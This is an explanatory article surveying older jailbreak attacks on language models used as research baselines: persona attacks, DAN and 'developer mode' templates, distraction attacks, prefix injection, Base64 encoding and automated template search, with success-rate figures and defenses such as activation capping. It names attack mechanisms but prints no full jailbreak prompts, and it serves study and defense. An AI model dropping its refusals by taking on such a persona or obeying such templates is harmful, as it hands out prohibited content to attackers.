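# Earlier jailbreak attacks as baselines: persona, prompt-template and distraction attacks

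## What is a jailbreak, and what is a baseline attack for?

A jailbreak is an input that makes a safety-trained language model comply with a request it would normally refuse. Users began sharing such inputs on social media soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, and researchers have since developed many methods for producing them. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, compares 34 of these methods.

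Anyone who proposes a new attack has to show that it does something existing attacks do not. They usually do this by running some older attacks, called baseline attacks, on the same requests and the same model. Many baselines belong to three families. Persona attacks assign the model a character who would comply, prompt templates are fixed texts with a slot for any request, and distraction attacks place the request inside a larger, unrelated task.

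### How a model learns to refuse

Developers first train a language model to predict text from a very large and varied collection (pretraining), then train it to follow instructions and behave safely. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) explains that safety training typically adjusts the pretrained model using human preferences and feedback from other AI systems. People or models judge which answers are better, and training makes those kinds of answers more likely. For some requests, such as those for help with a crime, the better answer is a refusal.

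The leading developers keep their safety data private, but *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) released an open dataset that shows what such data can look like. It contains 262,000 request-response pairs. Some of the requests are openly harmful, and others are harmful requests wrapped in a jailbreak. The rest resemble one of these two kinds but are harmless, and are included to keep the model from refusing everything that looks suspicious.

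This training gives the model a tendency to refuse harmful requests rather than a list of forbidden topics to check, so it may answer a harmful request that reads differently enough from the training examples. Many services also screen inputs or outputs with a separate model, which the attacker must also get past.

Xu and colleagues put the definition of a jailbreak formally. Take a harmful request $P_{\text{harm}}$ that the target model $M$ (the model under attack) would refuse. The attacker applies a transformation $T$ to it and sends the result:

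$$P_j = T(P_{\text{harm}}), \qquad R = M(P_j)$$

The attack succeeds if $\text{Judge}(R, P_{\text{harm}}) = \text{true}$. The judge is the person, program or model that compares the response $R$ with the original request $P_{\text{harm}}$ and decides whether the response counts as a success. The judge is not given the rewritten request, because the rewriting may hide what the attacker wanted.

Wei and colleagues sorted responses by hand into refusals, on-topic answers to the original request, and unclear cases. They did not grade the answers for accuracy or quality, so success means only that the model failed to refuse, not that the attacker got a useful answer.

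Jailbreaking is easy to confuse with prompt injection and prompt leaking. *SoK* (Rababah, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses "prompt injection" for untrusted text that overrides the application developer's instructions to the model, and "prompt leaking" for extracting those hidden instructions. Usage varies, and *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) treats jailbreaks as one form of prompt injection.

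### A harmless example

Suppose a bookshop runs an assistant that must not reveal how a novel ends. A customer asks how a certain novel ends, and the assistant declines. (A real shop would probably set this rule with an instruction. Assume here that the assistant learned it in training, as a chat model learns to refuse.) The three older families, and the newer detail-based one, would each change the customer's question differently:

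- A persona attack would assign the assistant a character who gives away endings freely, and put the question to that character.
- A prompt template would be a text that somebody wrote in advance, with a slot for the title, so that it serves for any novel in the shop.
- A distraction attack would make the question one small part of a long job that has nothing to do with endings, such as drawing up a stock list.
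- A detail-based attack would surround the question with circumstances made up for this one novel, say a reading group that meets tonight and a copy with its last pages missing, so that it looks like an ordinary customer's query.

*LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) hypothesizes that a model may be more likely to answer a harmful request if it resembles a normal one. Detail-based attacks rely on this hypothesis by adding details about the requester's situation, since people who want help often describe theirs.

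The families overlap because many templates contain a persona, and published classifications divide them differently. The DAN prompt ("do anything now"), for example, is both a fixed text and a character. Luo and Han treat personas as one pattern among template attacks, and *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense* (2026) also counts role-play as a kind of template. Rababah and colleagues put character role-play in one group and DAN in another. Xu and colleagues list DAN under human-designed strategies and use "template" only for attacks that generate variants of ready-made prompts.

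These attacks are hard to sort because a single prompt can combine several tactics. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* used GPT-4 to identify the tactics in 666 prompts from a DAN collection and found an average of 6.57 per prompt. A success rate for "a template attack" therefore usually measures several tactics together and does not show which of them made the attack succeed.

### Access, turns, reach and feedback

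Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker needs. A black-box attack uses only the target model's inputs and outputs. In a white-box attack, the attacker can also see inside the model. According to *Addition by Subtraction* (2026), this lets the attacker compute gradients (which show how a small change to the input would shift the output), change the model's parameters, and manipulate its internal activations as it runs. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) adds a gray-box setting, in which the attacker sees partial signals such as the probabilities the model assigns to each piece of text. The categories overlap somewhat, because an attacker can optimize a text on an open model and then send it to a closed one. Everything the bookshop customer does above is black-box, since it takes only a chat window.

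A single-turn attack consists of one message. A multi-turn attack spreads over a conversation and uses the earlier exchanges to build up context.

A universal attack adds the same text to any request, whereas a request-specific attack needs new text each time. A prompt template is universal by design. The detail-based version is request-specific because the reading group and the damaged copy apply only to one question about one novel. Universal attacks are easy to reuse, but a developer who has seen the text can train the model to refuse it.

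A static attack, such as DAN, sends a fixed text, while an adaptive attack revises its text in response to the target model's answers. PAIR, a common baseline, is adaptive. It uses an auxiliary model (a second language model that the attacker uses) to write a prompt and revise it based on the target's responses. An attack can use an auxiliary model without being adaptive. Luo and Han class PAP, an attack based on persuasion, among those that a language model writes, but in Xu and colleagues' comparison it needs no feedback from the target.

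Wei and colleagues use "adaptive attack" in yet another sense. They count it as successful on a request if any of 28 attacks worked, which is a much easier standard to meet than success with a single attack.

### Why safety training fails: two proposed causes

The most common explanation for jailbreaks also comes from *Jailbroken*, in which Wei and colleagues proposed two causes. Recent work such as *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still builds on them.

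*Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* attributes some jailbreaks to competing objectives. Models are trained to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and stay safe, and an attacker can write a request that sets these objectives against each other. The paper's main example is prefix injection, which tells the model to begin its answer with a set affirmative phrase. The model writes the phrase because the instruction looks harmless and training penalizes refusing harmless instructions. It is then less likely to refuse, because refusals rarely follow such openings in the pretraining data.

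Wei and colleagues tested this on 32 harmful requests taken or adapted from the developers' own safety testing. GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to 22% of them with prefix injection, 6% when a neutral greeting replaced the affirmative phrase, and 3% with no attack. They ran a similar check on response constraints, which are instructions about the form or content of the answer. Constraints that ruled out the usual ways of refusing got answers to 25% of the requests, and the opposite constraints got none. The direction of both differences fits the explanation, but the exact sizes deserve little weight because 22% of 32 requests is only seven and 6% is two.

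The other proposed cause is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand requests in a form it never learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues showed this with requests in Base64, a standard encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to 34% of them. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, was less vulnerable. It gave on-topic answers to 3%, and 91% of its responses were unclear, apparently because it could not read the encoding.

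Competing objectives would explain a failure in the bookshop if the assistant's training to follow instructions kept it in character and led it to break its rule about endings. Mismatched generalization would explain the failure if the assistant had learned to decline the plain question but its training had never included that question inside a stock list. Wei and colleagues draw roughly this distinction, explaining DAN by its dense instructions for playing a character and listing long runs of unrelated requests under mismatched generalization. Both causes could apply to the same attack, such as a long and peculiar persona text.

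Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they could confirm their two hypotheses only indirectly, because the models were closed. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the pair a prominent hypothesis and said the reasons for the failures were not sufficiently understood.

### Attack success rate

The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests for which the judge marks the response as harmful. For a set of requests $D$,

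$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} I(d)$$

where $I(d)$ is 1 if the attack on request $d$ succeeded and 0 if it did not. If an attacker tries for the endings of 100 novels and the judge finds that the assistant gave away 30, the ASR is 30/100, or 30%.

The ASR is simple to calculate when the attacker sends each request once. However, models usually answer with some randomness, and many studies try each request several times. Suppose the attacker asks about each of the 100 novels five times. For 20 novels the assistant reveals the ending on two of the five tries, and for the other 80 it never does. Counted over all attempts, the ASR is 40/500, or 8%. If a novel counts as a success when at least one try reveals its ending, the ASR is 20/100, or 20%. Luo and Han found both conventions in use.

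Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name "attack success rate" (ASR) is misleading, because it measures how many of the attacker's goals were met, regardless of how many attempts that took. A request with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, the number of tries they take from a published study. Judges also make mistakes, and researchers disagree about which judge to trust.

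### What a comparison can show

An ASR of 60% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same requests succeed without an attack. Some papers call these plain requests "the baseline", which is easy to confuse with a baseline attack. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) use the word this way in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. They sent 264 plain requests to eight open-weight models, then sent versions rewritten with eleven known attacks. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, so the attacks added only about 7.6 percentage points.

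An attack can do worse than no attack. When Luo and Han allowed five tries per request on GPT-4o, plain requests succeeded 7% of the time and three persona attacks 0%.

Comparing an attack with the plain request shows whether it works at all, while comparing it with a baseline attack shows whether it improves on existing methods. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* introduces an attack method that barely beat the older PAIR on ordinary attack success rate on GPT-4, 79.9% against 78.6%, and did slightly worse than PAIR on the small open model Vicuna-7B. The difference was larger on a measure of the ability to find up to five distinct successful attacks within 30 tries, where the new method scored 60.1 on GPT-4 and PAIR scored 44.9. The comparison with PAIR therefore shows that the new method's contribution is the variety of attacks it finds rather than its 79.9% success rate.

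However, the comparison is less informative if the baseline is weak. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each plain request from Llama 2 7B Chat, at a setting that makes answers very random, and reached an ASR of 83%. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model, with a different judge and about as many tries. They conclude that a new attack scored on its best of many tries should first have to beat simple repetition.

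Older attacks are also used to test defenses. *TERM* (2026) compares defenses on seven older attack families, including a persona attack, and uses the same attack texts for every defense on a given model so that differences in results come from the defenses. Fixed texts make the comparison fair, but they also become outdated. Luo and Han suspect that developers have trained recent models against well-known personas, which would explain why those attacks did worse than the plain request. A new attack that outperforms such a baseline may therefore still do worse than simply asking.

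## What do persona attacks rely on?

Persona attacks rely on a model's tendency to stay in character once it has accepted a role, even when it has been trained to refuse the request. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher et al., 2026) gives a reason to expect this. Pretraining teaches a model to continue text by any kind of speaker, and later training teaches it to play one in particular, a helpful and harmless assistant. If refusing is part of the assistant's behavior, a model playing a different character may stop refusing.

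This explanation, a case of Wei and colleagues' competing objectives, remains a hypothesis, but researchers have tested parts of it.

### How firmly does a model keep to a character?

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters in conversations of more than 100 rounds, and asked them test questions at ten points in each conversation. At the start, models playing a character answered more unsafe questions than the same models without one, even though the characters came from a general role-play benchmark and not from an attack. Models playing a character also refused more harmless questions. Later in the conversations, the models slipped out of character and refused unsafe questions about as often as they did without one.

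So the premise holds at first and then weakens. Lu and colleagues saw a similar weakening in a single conversation with Qwen 3 32B, which they had told to play a broker of inside information. The model answered several unethical questions in character. After a series of ordinary requests for explanations, it drifted back towards its usual behavior, and it refused the next harmful question in half of the reruns.

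In *Persona Attack*, Park, Ju and colleagues (2026) report the opposite trend: the success rate rises as a conversation goes on and reaches 95% in the best configuration. The results probably differ because Luz de Araujo and colleagues set the character once and then held a normal conversation, whereas Park and colleagues' attacker keeps adding instructions.

The choice of character also affects how often the model gives harmful answers. In another test, Lu and colleagues had Qwen 3 32B play one of 275 roles for one turn and then asked it a harmful question. The further the role had moved the model from its default character, the more often it gave a harmful answer, with a moderate correlation (0.39 to 0.52 across their tests). But the demon role produced more harmful answers than the angel role, even though the two are about equally far from the assistant. Leaving the default character seems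 to make harmful behavior possible, and the new character's traits affect whether it happens.

### A character for the model and a role for the user

A persona attack changes who the model is supposed to be, but an attacker can instead make a claim about who is asking. In the bookshop, a customer who says she is a teacher preparing a class on the novel claims a role for herself without changing the assistant's role. Papers sometimes call both the assigned character and the claimed role "personas", but detail-based attacks use only the claim about the requester.

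*Who's asking?* (Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) tested how claims about the user affect Llama 2 13B Chat's responses to 100 harmful requests, which a language model had reworded to look less suspicious. The model answered 39% of these requests when nothing was added. The researchers then put about 100 first-person statements in front of each request, all expressing one trait of the user, such as altruism or selfishness. Of the four favorable traits, only curiosity raised the response rate significantly, and most of the unfavorable ones lowered it. Directly telling the model to comply had almost no effect.

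Ghandeharioun and colleagues suspect that the model treats people who announce their own good character as less trustworthy. Its picture of the user did affect its answers, since the response rate rose to 52% when they altered its internal activations to make the user seem less selfish. However, a hundred statements about one's own virtues do not resemble an ordinary query, and the prefixes made the model refuse harmless requests more often too. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the effect of a short, plausible reason for asking, and it mostly tested one model that is now old.

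### The persona modulation experiment

Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, ran an early large test of persona attacks. Writing a persona prompt by hand took them between one and four hours, so they had GPT-4 do it as an auxiliary model. They listed 43 categories of content that providers prohibit. For each category GPT-4 wrote one question, five characters who would be willing to answer it, and three prompts per character. Each target model then answered every prompt three times, which gives

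$$43 \times 5 \times 3 \times 3 = 1{,}935$$

responses per model. For comparison, each model also answered every question 20 times with no character, or 860 times in all. The attack was static, because GPT-4 wrote the prompts without seeing the target's answers.

| Target model | Harmful responses, no persona | Harmful responses, with persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.23% | 42.48% |
| Claude 2 | 1.40% | 61.03% |
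| Vicuna-33B | 0.23% | 35.92% |

The paper's text swaps the rates for Claude 2 and Vicuna in one place. Its results table gives the correct rates, and the breakdown by category agrees with the table.

Shah and colleagues describe the change for GPT-4 as a 185-fold increase. That multiple is sensitive to small changes because the starting rate of 0.23% represents only two harmful responses out of 860. With one instead of two, the increase would have been 370-fold. The rate of 42.48% is based on far more data.

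GPT-4's safeguards kept it from writing very explicit questions, so some of the test questions were mild. For the category of advocating genocide, it wrote a question about population control. A model can answer that question harmlessly, so the low rates of harmful answers without a persona do not show that the models were refusing. "Harmful" here describes the answer, not necessarily the request. Some of the successes are therefore not jailbreaks in the strict sense, because the model would have answered the question anyway and the persona only changed what it said.

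The results by category partly fit this reading. Averaged over the three models, the rate was 96.30% for promoting xenophobia and 80.74% for promoting sexism, where an opinion voiced in character is enough to count. It was 10.37% for spreading malware and 2.96% for encouraging theft. Exceptions include tax evasion, at 67.41%.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

The judge in this experiment was GPT-4 again, so Shah and colleagues checked it against their own labels on 300 responses. Its precision was 91%, meaning that 91% of the responses it flagged really were harmful. Its F1 score was 76%. F1 combines precision $P$ with recall $R$, the share of harmful responses that the judge flags:

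$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} \quad\Rightarrow\quad R = \frac{F_1 P}{2P - F_1} = \frac{0.76 \times 0.91}{1.82 - 0.76} \approx 0.652$$

So the judge caught about 65% of the harmful responses and missed the rest. (The paper's appendix gives 66%, and the gap comes from rounding.) To estimate the true rate for GPT-4, keep the 91% of flagged responses that were really harmful and scale up for the ones the judge missed:

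$$42.48\% \times \frac{0.91}{0.652} \approx 59\%$$

The 59% estimate assumes that the judge made mistakes at the same rates on GPT-4's persona responses as on the labelled sample, which mixed responses with and without personas. It may not have. The published figures imply that the judge wrongly flagged about eight of the sample's 180 harmless responses, or roughly 4%. At that rate it would have flagged about 38 of GPT-4's 860 responses without a persona, but it flagged only two. Its error rates clearly depend on the material, so the estimate is rough, but it does suggest that the published 42.48% is more likely too low than too high.

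### Does persona modulation still work?

Lu and colleagues reused Shah and colleagues' attack dataset on three newer open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They sampled 1,100 persona and question pairs. Depending on the model, 65.3% to 88.5% of the responses were harmful, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the model received the question alone. Their judge agreed with a human on 91.6% of 200 responses.

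In *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde*, Collu, Janssen-Groesbeek and colleagues (2023) tried to reproduce the method, but the model kept flagging the prompts as policy violations. Luo and Han also reported a 0% success rate for three persona attacks on GPT-4o, although they used well-known persona texts rather than ones written for each topic. The differing results can all be right, because developers differ in which attacks they train against. But they mean that persona attacks have no single success rate for a new attack to beat.

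Persona effects in general may also shrink as models improve. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models personas defined by gender, race, religion or disability. The personas changed refusal rates less in the more capable models. The tasks were harmless, though, so this is only indirect evidence about attacks.

### Impersonation through personality traits

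Persona prompts such as DAN tell the model openly that its rules no longer apply. Collu and colleagues instead give the model a long biography of a character with untrustworthy traits and talk to the character before making the request. They intend for the model to break its rules as a by-product of playing the part well.

The experiment tested 40 prohibited requests on two models and included weaker versions of the persona for comparison. The table shows the number of requests for which the model gave the prohibited information, with or without a disclaimer.

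| What the model receives | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No character | 1 | 0 |
| A common name (two tried) | 4 to 5 | 13 to 14 |
| An invented villain's name (four tried) | 2 to 27 | 27 to 31 |
| A full biography | 38 | 40 |

Role-play with an ordinary name had little effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo. A name alone could have much more effect if the model associated it with the right kind of person, and the biography had the most. This comparison supports the premise better than a single success rate would, because it separates the effect of playing any role from the effect of playing a character who would willingly comply. However, the last row is not strictly comparable with the others, because each biography was tested on only the ten requests in its character's own field, while each name was tested on all 40.

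The study also found that the models dropped the character when a request was explicit. The automated version of the attack therefore uses an auxiliary model to reword each request to suit a conversation with the character. This changes the request as well as the model's role, so the result cannot be attributed to the persona alone. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) addresses this by studying the persona, the scenario framing and the added instructions separately.

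In the conference version, published in April 2026, Collu and colleagues report success on 39 of 40 requests for GPT-4o-mini and 40 of 40 for GPT-4.1-mini. They counted a request as a success if any of 20 runs succeeded, which is a generous standard. The evidence on the newest models in the study, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, covers only two requests each.

### Evolved persona prompts

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts*, used a genetic algorithm to search for persona prompts. They started from 35 descriptions of characters in novels and films. In each of 40 rounds, a language model merged or rewrote some of the descriptions, and the algorithm kept those that led to the fewest refusals. The finished prompts don't mention any particular request, so an attacker can reuse the same one with different requests.

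Zhang and colleagues summarize the result as a 50 to 70% reduction in refusals across several models, and a gain of 10 to 20% in success when the persona accompanies another attack. The detailed figures are more interesting than the summary. These are for GPT-4o on 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a common test set:

| Attack | Refusals | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 99.2% | 3.7% |
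| Evolved persona | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| PAP (persuasion) | 57.7% | 54.6% |
| PAP with evolved persona | 0.8% | 71.2% |

The persona removed almost all of GPT-4o's refusals but barely helped the attacker, because the model gave evasive responses instead of answering the request. On a second test set the persona did slightly better, raising success from 25.7% to 33.5%. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) reports a similar gap between reducing refusals and getting useful answers. Pushing a small Llama model's activations towards compliance cut refusals from 97% to 2%, but more than half of the responses were incoherent or leaked only fragments. A study that counts every non-refusal as a success, as Wei and colleagues' study did for any on-topic answer, could therefore make a persona attack look much stronger than it is.

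The success rate may have been low because the algorithm selected for fewer refusals, which it achieved, rather than for harmful answers. When Zhang and colleagues selected for harmful answers instead, the success rate of the persona alone rose from 28.8% to 45.1% on GPT-4o-mini with the second test set. But the persona then no longer improved the other attacks they combined it with.

Across the two GPT models, both test sets and four partner attacks, the effect of combining attacks ranges from a loss of 2.4 percentage points in success rate to a gain of 27.4. Small differences in these tables deserve caution because the two measures can conflict. For one of the older attacks on GPT-4o, the refusal classifier marked 95.4% of responses as refusals while the judge marked 43.1% as harmful, so at least 38.5% were marked as both. Zhang and colleagues note that some responses open with a refusal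 and then give harmful information anyway, but they do not say how common this is in that case.

The prompts also transferred unevenly. A persona evolved on GPT-4o-mini cut refusals on GPT-4o to 1.5%, but on Llama 3.1 8B only to 87.5%.

### Defending the default persona

If persona attacks work by drawing a model away from its default character, a developer can try to keep it in that character. The easiest way is to add an instruction. Zhang and colleagues told the model not to take on a bad persona, and refusals on AdvBench recovered from 0.8% to 48.5% on GPT-4o, but only from 1.3% to 5.0% on GPT-4o-mini. A developer can also assign a protective persona. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports that a safety-monitor persona raised the refusal of attacks on the JailbreakBench test set from 53.2% to 70.9%. Both defences help, but they rely on the model following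 the developer's instruction about its character over the attacker's.

Lu and colleagues intervene inside the model instead. They recorded its activations while it answered questions as itself and while it answered them in character, for 275 characters. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, which they call the Assistant Axis. A response's position along it indicates how close the model is to its default character. Their defence, activation capping, stops that position from falling too low:

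$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here $h$ is the activation at one layer (one stage of the model's computation), $v$ is the axis, $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the position along it, and $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed. For example, let $v$ have length one and $\tau$ be 5. If the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If a persona attack has pulled the position down to 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds $2v$ and brings the position back to 5. The rest of the activation, which carries the content of the conversation, doesn't change.

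Lu and colleagues applied the cap to Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. It cut harmful responses to the persona attacks by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The attacks had succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time across the three models, so a 60% cut would still leave roughly 26% to 35% of responses harmful. The 60% figure may be too high, because the researchers compared many settings on prompts from the same attack dataset and reported the best one.

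When they pushed the models towards the assistant end of the axis in a related test, harmful responses fell much more than refusals rose. The models mostly engaged with the question and steered it towards a harmless answer, so the refusal rate doesn't capture most of the method's benefit.

Suppressing the persona may work best when combined with amplifying refusal. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tested both interventions against role-play attacks, including on models that do not use the standard transformer design. The attacks succeeded 79.5% of the time with persona suppression alone, 38.0% with refusal amplification alone, and 17.5% with both.

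Activation capping requires access to the model's internals, so only a developer or host can apply it. Lu and colleagues did not test it on frontier models or on models that reason before answering. Their jailbreak tests used persona attacks, which move the model along the axis. In ordinary conversations, practical how-to questions were among the messages that kept the models closest to the default character. A detail-based attack resembles such a question, so the model might answer it while staying in its default character, and the cap would then have no effect.

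## What do prompt-template attacks rely on?

Most prompt-template attacks rely on the same weakness as persona attacks, because they get the model to comply by giving it a character to play. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, sorted 78 templates that users had shared online, and their figures imply that 70 of them gave ChatGPT a persona. The slot in a template lets an attacker reuse the text for any request, but it doesn't explain why the model complies. Template attacks also rely on the developer not having trained the model to refuse the template's particular text.

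Reuse makes templates cheap. An attacker doesn't need to know why a template works, and neither does anyone who copies it.

But a text that never changes is easy to recognize. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Do Anything Now* that jailbreak prompts shared online averaged 555 tokens (words or pieces of words). If an attacker adds a 15-token question to a prompt of that length, about 97% of the message is the same every time. Users also publish these prompts, so developers can easily find copies.

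Recognizing templates in general is harder than recognizing one known text. Shen and colleagues compared prompts by meaning and found that most jailbreak prompts were close to ordinary role-play requests. A filter based on meaning would therefore risk blocking people who only want to role-play.

### DAN and "developer mode"

Shen and colleagues' collection of jailbreak prompts starts in December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, and has fewer than ten from that month. Its first DAN prompt appeared on Reddit on 8 January 2023, though earlier copies may have circulated in places the researchers did not search. The prompt gives ChatGPT a character and repeats that this character doesn't have to follow the rules. Variants reached other forums and Discord about a month later. CNBC had published a story on the ChatGPT jailbreak by 6 February (cited in *Don't Listen To Me*, 2024).

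"Developer mode" prompts tell the model to act as if it were in a special mode without restrictions. They usually add other tactics, such as cancelling earlier instructions and insisting on an answer even when the model doesn't know one. The first such prompt in the collection dates from 8 February 2023. These prompts averaged 934 tokens, more than twice the average of 426 for the original DAN group.

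Users numbered successive versions of DAN like software releases. Liu and colleagues tried four of them on 40 prohibited questions, five times each:

| Version | Successes in 200 attempts | Successes without the two unrestricted categories (150 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| DAN 5.0 | 93 | 43 |
| DAN 7.0 | 196 | 146 |
| DAN 8.6 | 197 | 147 |
| DAN 9.0 | 200 | 150 |

The last column leaves out questions about political campaigning and government decisions. Every template succeeded on those every time, and GPT-4 also answered them without a template. On the remaining questions, the oldest version worked 29% of the time and the newest always worked.

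Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenAI noticing the older versions of the prompt and starting to block them. That may be right, but the later versions may also have been better written from the start. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers would have had to test DAN 5.0 on the version of ChatGPT available when that prompt first appeared.

The original DAN group disappears from Shen and colleagues' data after October 2023, and they also attribute this to OpenAI's countermeasures. Some users seem to have expected such countermeasures. On Discord, people who shared one group of prompts asked others not to post them publicly, to avoid detection. Those prompts took more than 100 days to reach Reddit and the prompt-sharing websites.

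### Two early surveys

Liu and colleagues took their 78 templates from a single website, up to 27 April 2023. Three of them sorted the templates by hand into ten patterns, which they grouped into three overlapping types:

- Pretending (76 templates) changes the setting of the conversation, for example to a game, but still asks the question.
- Privilege escalation (14 templates) claims a mode or status in which the restrictions don't apply.
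- Attention shifting (5 templates) turns the question into a different task, such as continuing a text.

They then ran every template with every question five times on two models, which gives

$$78 \times 40 \times 5 \times 2 = 31{,}200$$

queries, and judged the answers by hand. The templates succeeded 87.2% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 74.6% on GPT-4. (The paper's text gives 87.2% as the GPT-4 rate in one place, but its tables show that this is the figure for GPT-3.5 Turbo.)

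The survey also ranks the ten patterns, with simulated jailbreaking first at 93.5% and program execution last at 69.0%. The ranking deserves little weight because the number of attempts implies that each of these rates comes from only two templates.

Shen and colleagues worked on a larger scale, gathering 15,140 prompts from 14 sources between December 2022 and December 2023. They identified 1,405 as jailbreak prompts, mostly from the labels users had given them, and grouped these by similarity of wording into 131 communities, of which only 11 had nine or more members. Most of the people sharing jailbreak prompts were amateurs, and 79% of the 803 accounts that shared them did so only once.

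The main test combined five prompts from each of the 11 large communities with 30 questions in each of 13 prohibited categories. Each combination ran five times, for 107,250 queries per model. The average success rate was 68.5% on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the best prompt succeeded almost every time on each model. Longer prompts were not significantly more successful than shorter ones.

Both averages include categories that the models answered without any attack. GPT-3.5 answered 96.7% of the plain questions about political lobbying, and adding a jailbreak prompt lowered this to 89.6% because some of the prompts themselves caused refusals. The table compares the published averages with averages over only the categories that the model usually refused.

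| Survey and model | Categories | Plain request | With template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, GPT-4 | All 8 | 29.0% | 74.6% |
| Liu and colleagues, GPT-4 | 6 with restrictions | 5.3% | 66.1% |
| Shen and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | All 13 | 41.0% | 68.5% |
| Shen and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | 6 with a plain rate below 15% | 8.8% | 59.7% |

Leaving out the unrestricted categories lowers the success rate with templates, but it lowers the rate without them further, so the templates look more effective. In Shen and colleagues' data, the gain rises from about 28 percentage points to 51. The two surveys' results are also closer when those categories are excluded. In early 2023, a typical public template got answers to roughly 60 to 66% of the questions that these models normally refused. This probably overstates how well an average attempt worked, since users are more likely to share prompts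 that succeed.

### From collecting templates to searching for them

People can write only a limited number of templates by hand. *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) automated the writing with fuzzing, a software-testing method that feeds a program many altered inputs to find the ones that make it fail. GPTFuzzer starts from human-written templates, called seeds. In each round it picks a seed, alters it, inserts a request and sends the result to the target model. If the judge marks the answer as a success, the altered template joins the pool of seeds and may be altered again later.

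Yu and colleagues searched for templates adaptively, but the templates this produced are static attacks. They accepted only seed templates that fit any question, and they converted multi-turn templates into single messages.

Yu and colleagues motivate the method with a template that worked on the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 but failed on its successor. An altered version worked on both. They conclude that training a model against known templates can leave it open to variations of them. They report success rates above 90% on ChatGPT and Llama 2, even when the search began with templates that had failed.

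*AutoDAN* (2023) treats the writing of a jailbreak prompt as an optimization problem. It uses a genetic algorithm, the kind of search that Zhang and colleagues later applied to personas, and it aims for prompts that are stealthy as well as effective. (A different attack, which relies on gradients, has the same name, so it is worth checking which one a paper used as its baseline.)

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* also starts from users' real jailbreak attempts, but collects the tactics in them instead of the whole texts. The researchers first identified tactics by hand, then used GPT-4 to find more. The method builds new attacks from these tactics, so it does not depend on any one text staying unknown. The researchers also used the tactics to make the open safety dataset described earlier, so that a model could learn from many combinations of them and not just a few famous prompts.

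These search methods are not fully independent of the older attacks. Shen and colleagues point out that methods for generating jailbreaks often build on prompts that users had already shared. An attack that outperforms both DAN and GPTFuzzer has therefore beaten two closely related baselines, and both may be weak if the developer has trained the model against the public templates.

### Do templates lose force between model versions?

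Shen and colleagues ran the same 55 prompts on three versions of GPT-3.5 from 2023:

| Version | Plain request | Average of 55 prompts | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

Between June and November, the templates' average success rate fell by more than 50 percentage points, while the rate for plain requests hardly changed, so OpenAI had not made the model stricter about the questions themselves. On the November version, asking the question plainly would have worked much better than using a typical template.

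Shen and colleagues also put harmless questions, such as a simple sum, into the prompts that had stopped working, and the November version refused those too. Models are not trained to refuse arithmetic, so the template itself must have triggered the refusals. They suspect that an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreak prompts caused the change, but could not tell whether it was part of the model or a separate filter.

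The safeguard also worked against less famous prompts. In a sample of 129 prompts from the smaller communities, average success fell from 61.4% in June to 16.2% in November, though three of them still worked more than 80% of the time. The safeguard depended partly on wording. When the researchers had the 55 prompts reworded automatically, average success rose to between 27% and 39%, depending on the method, which was still far below the June rate.

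General-purpose filters were much less effective. Shen and colleagues tested three on the March version, and the best lowered the average success rate by only 9.1 percentage points.

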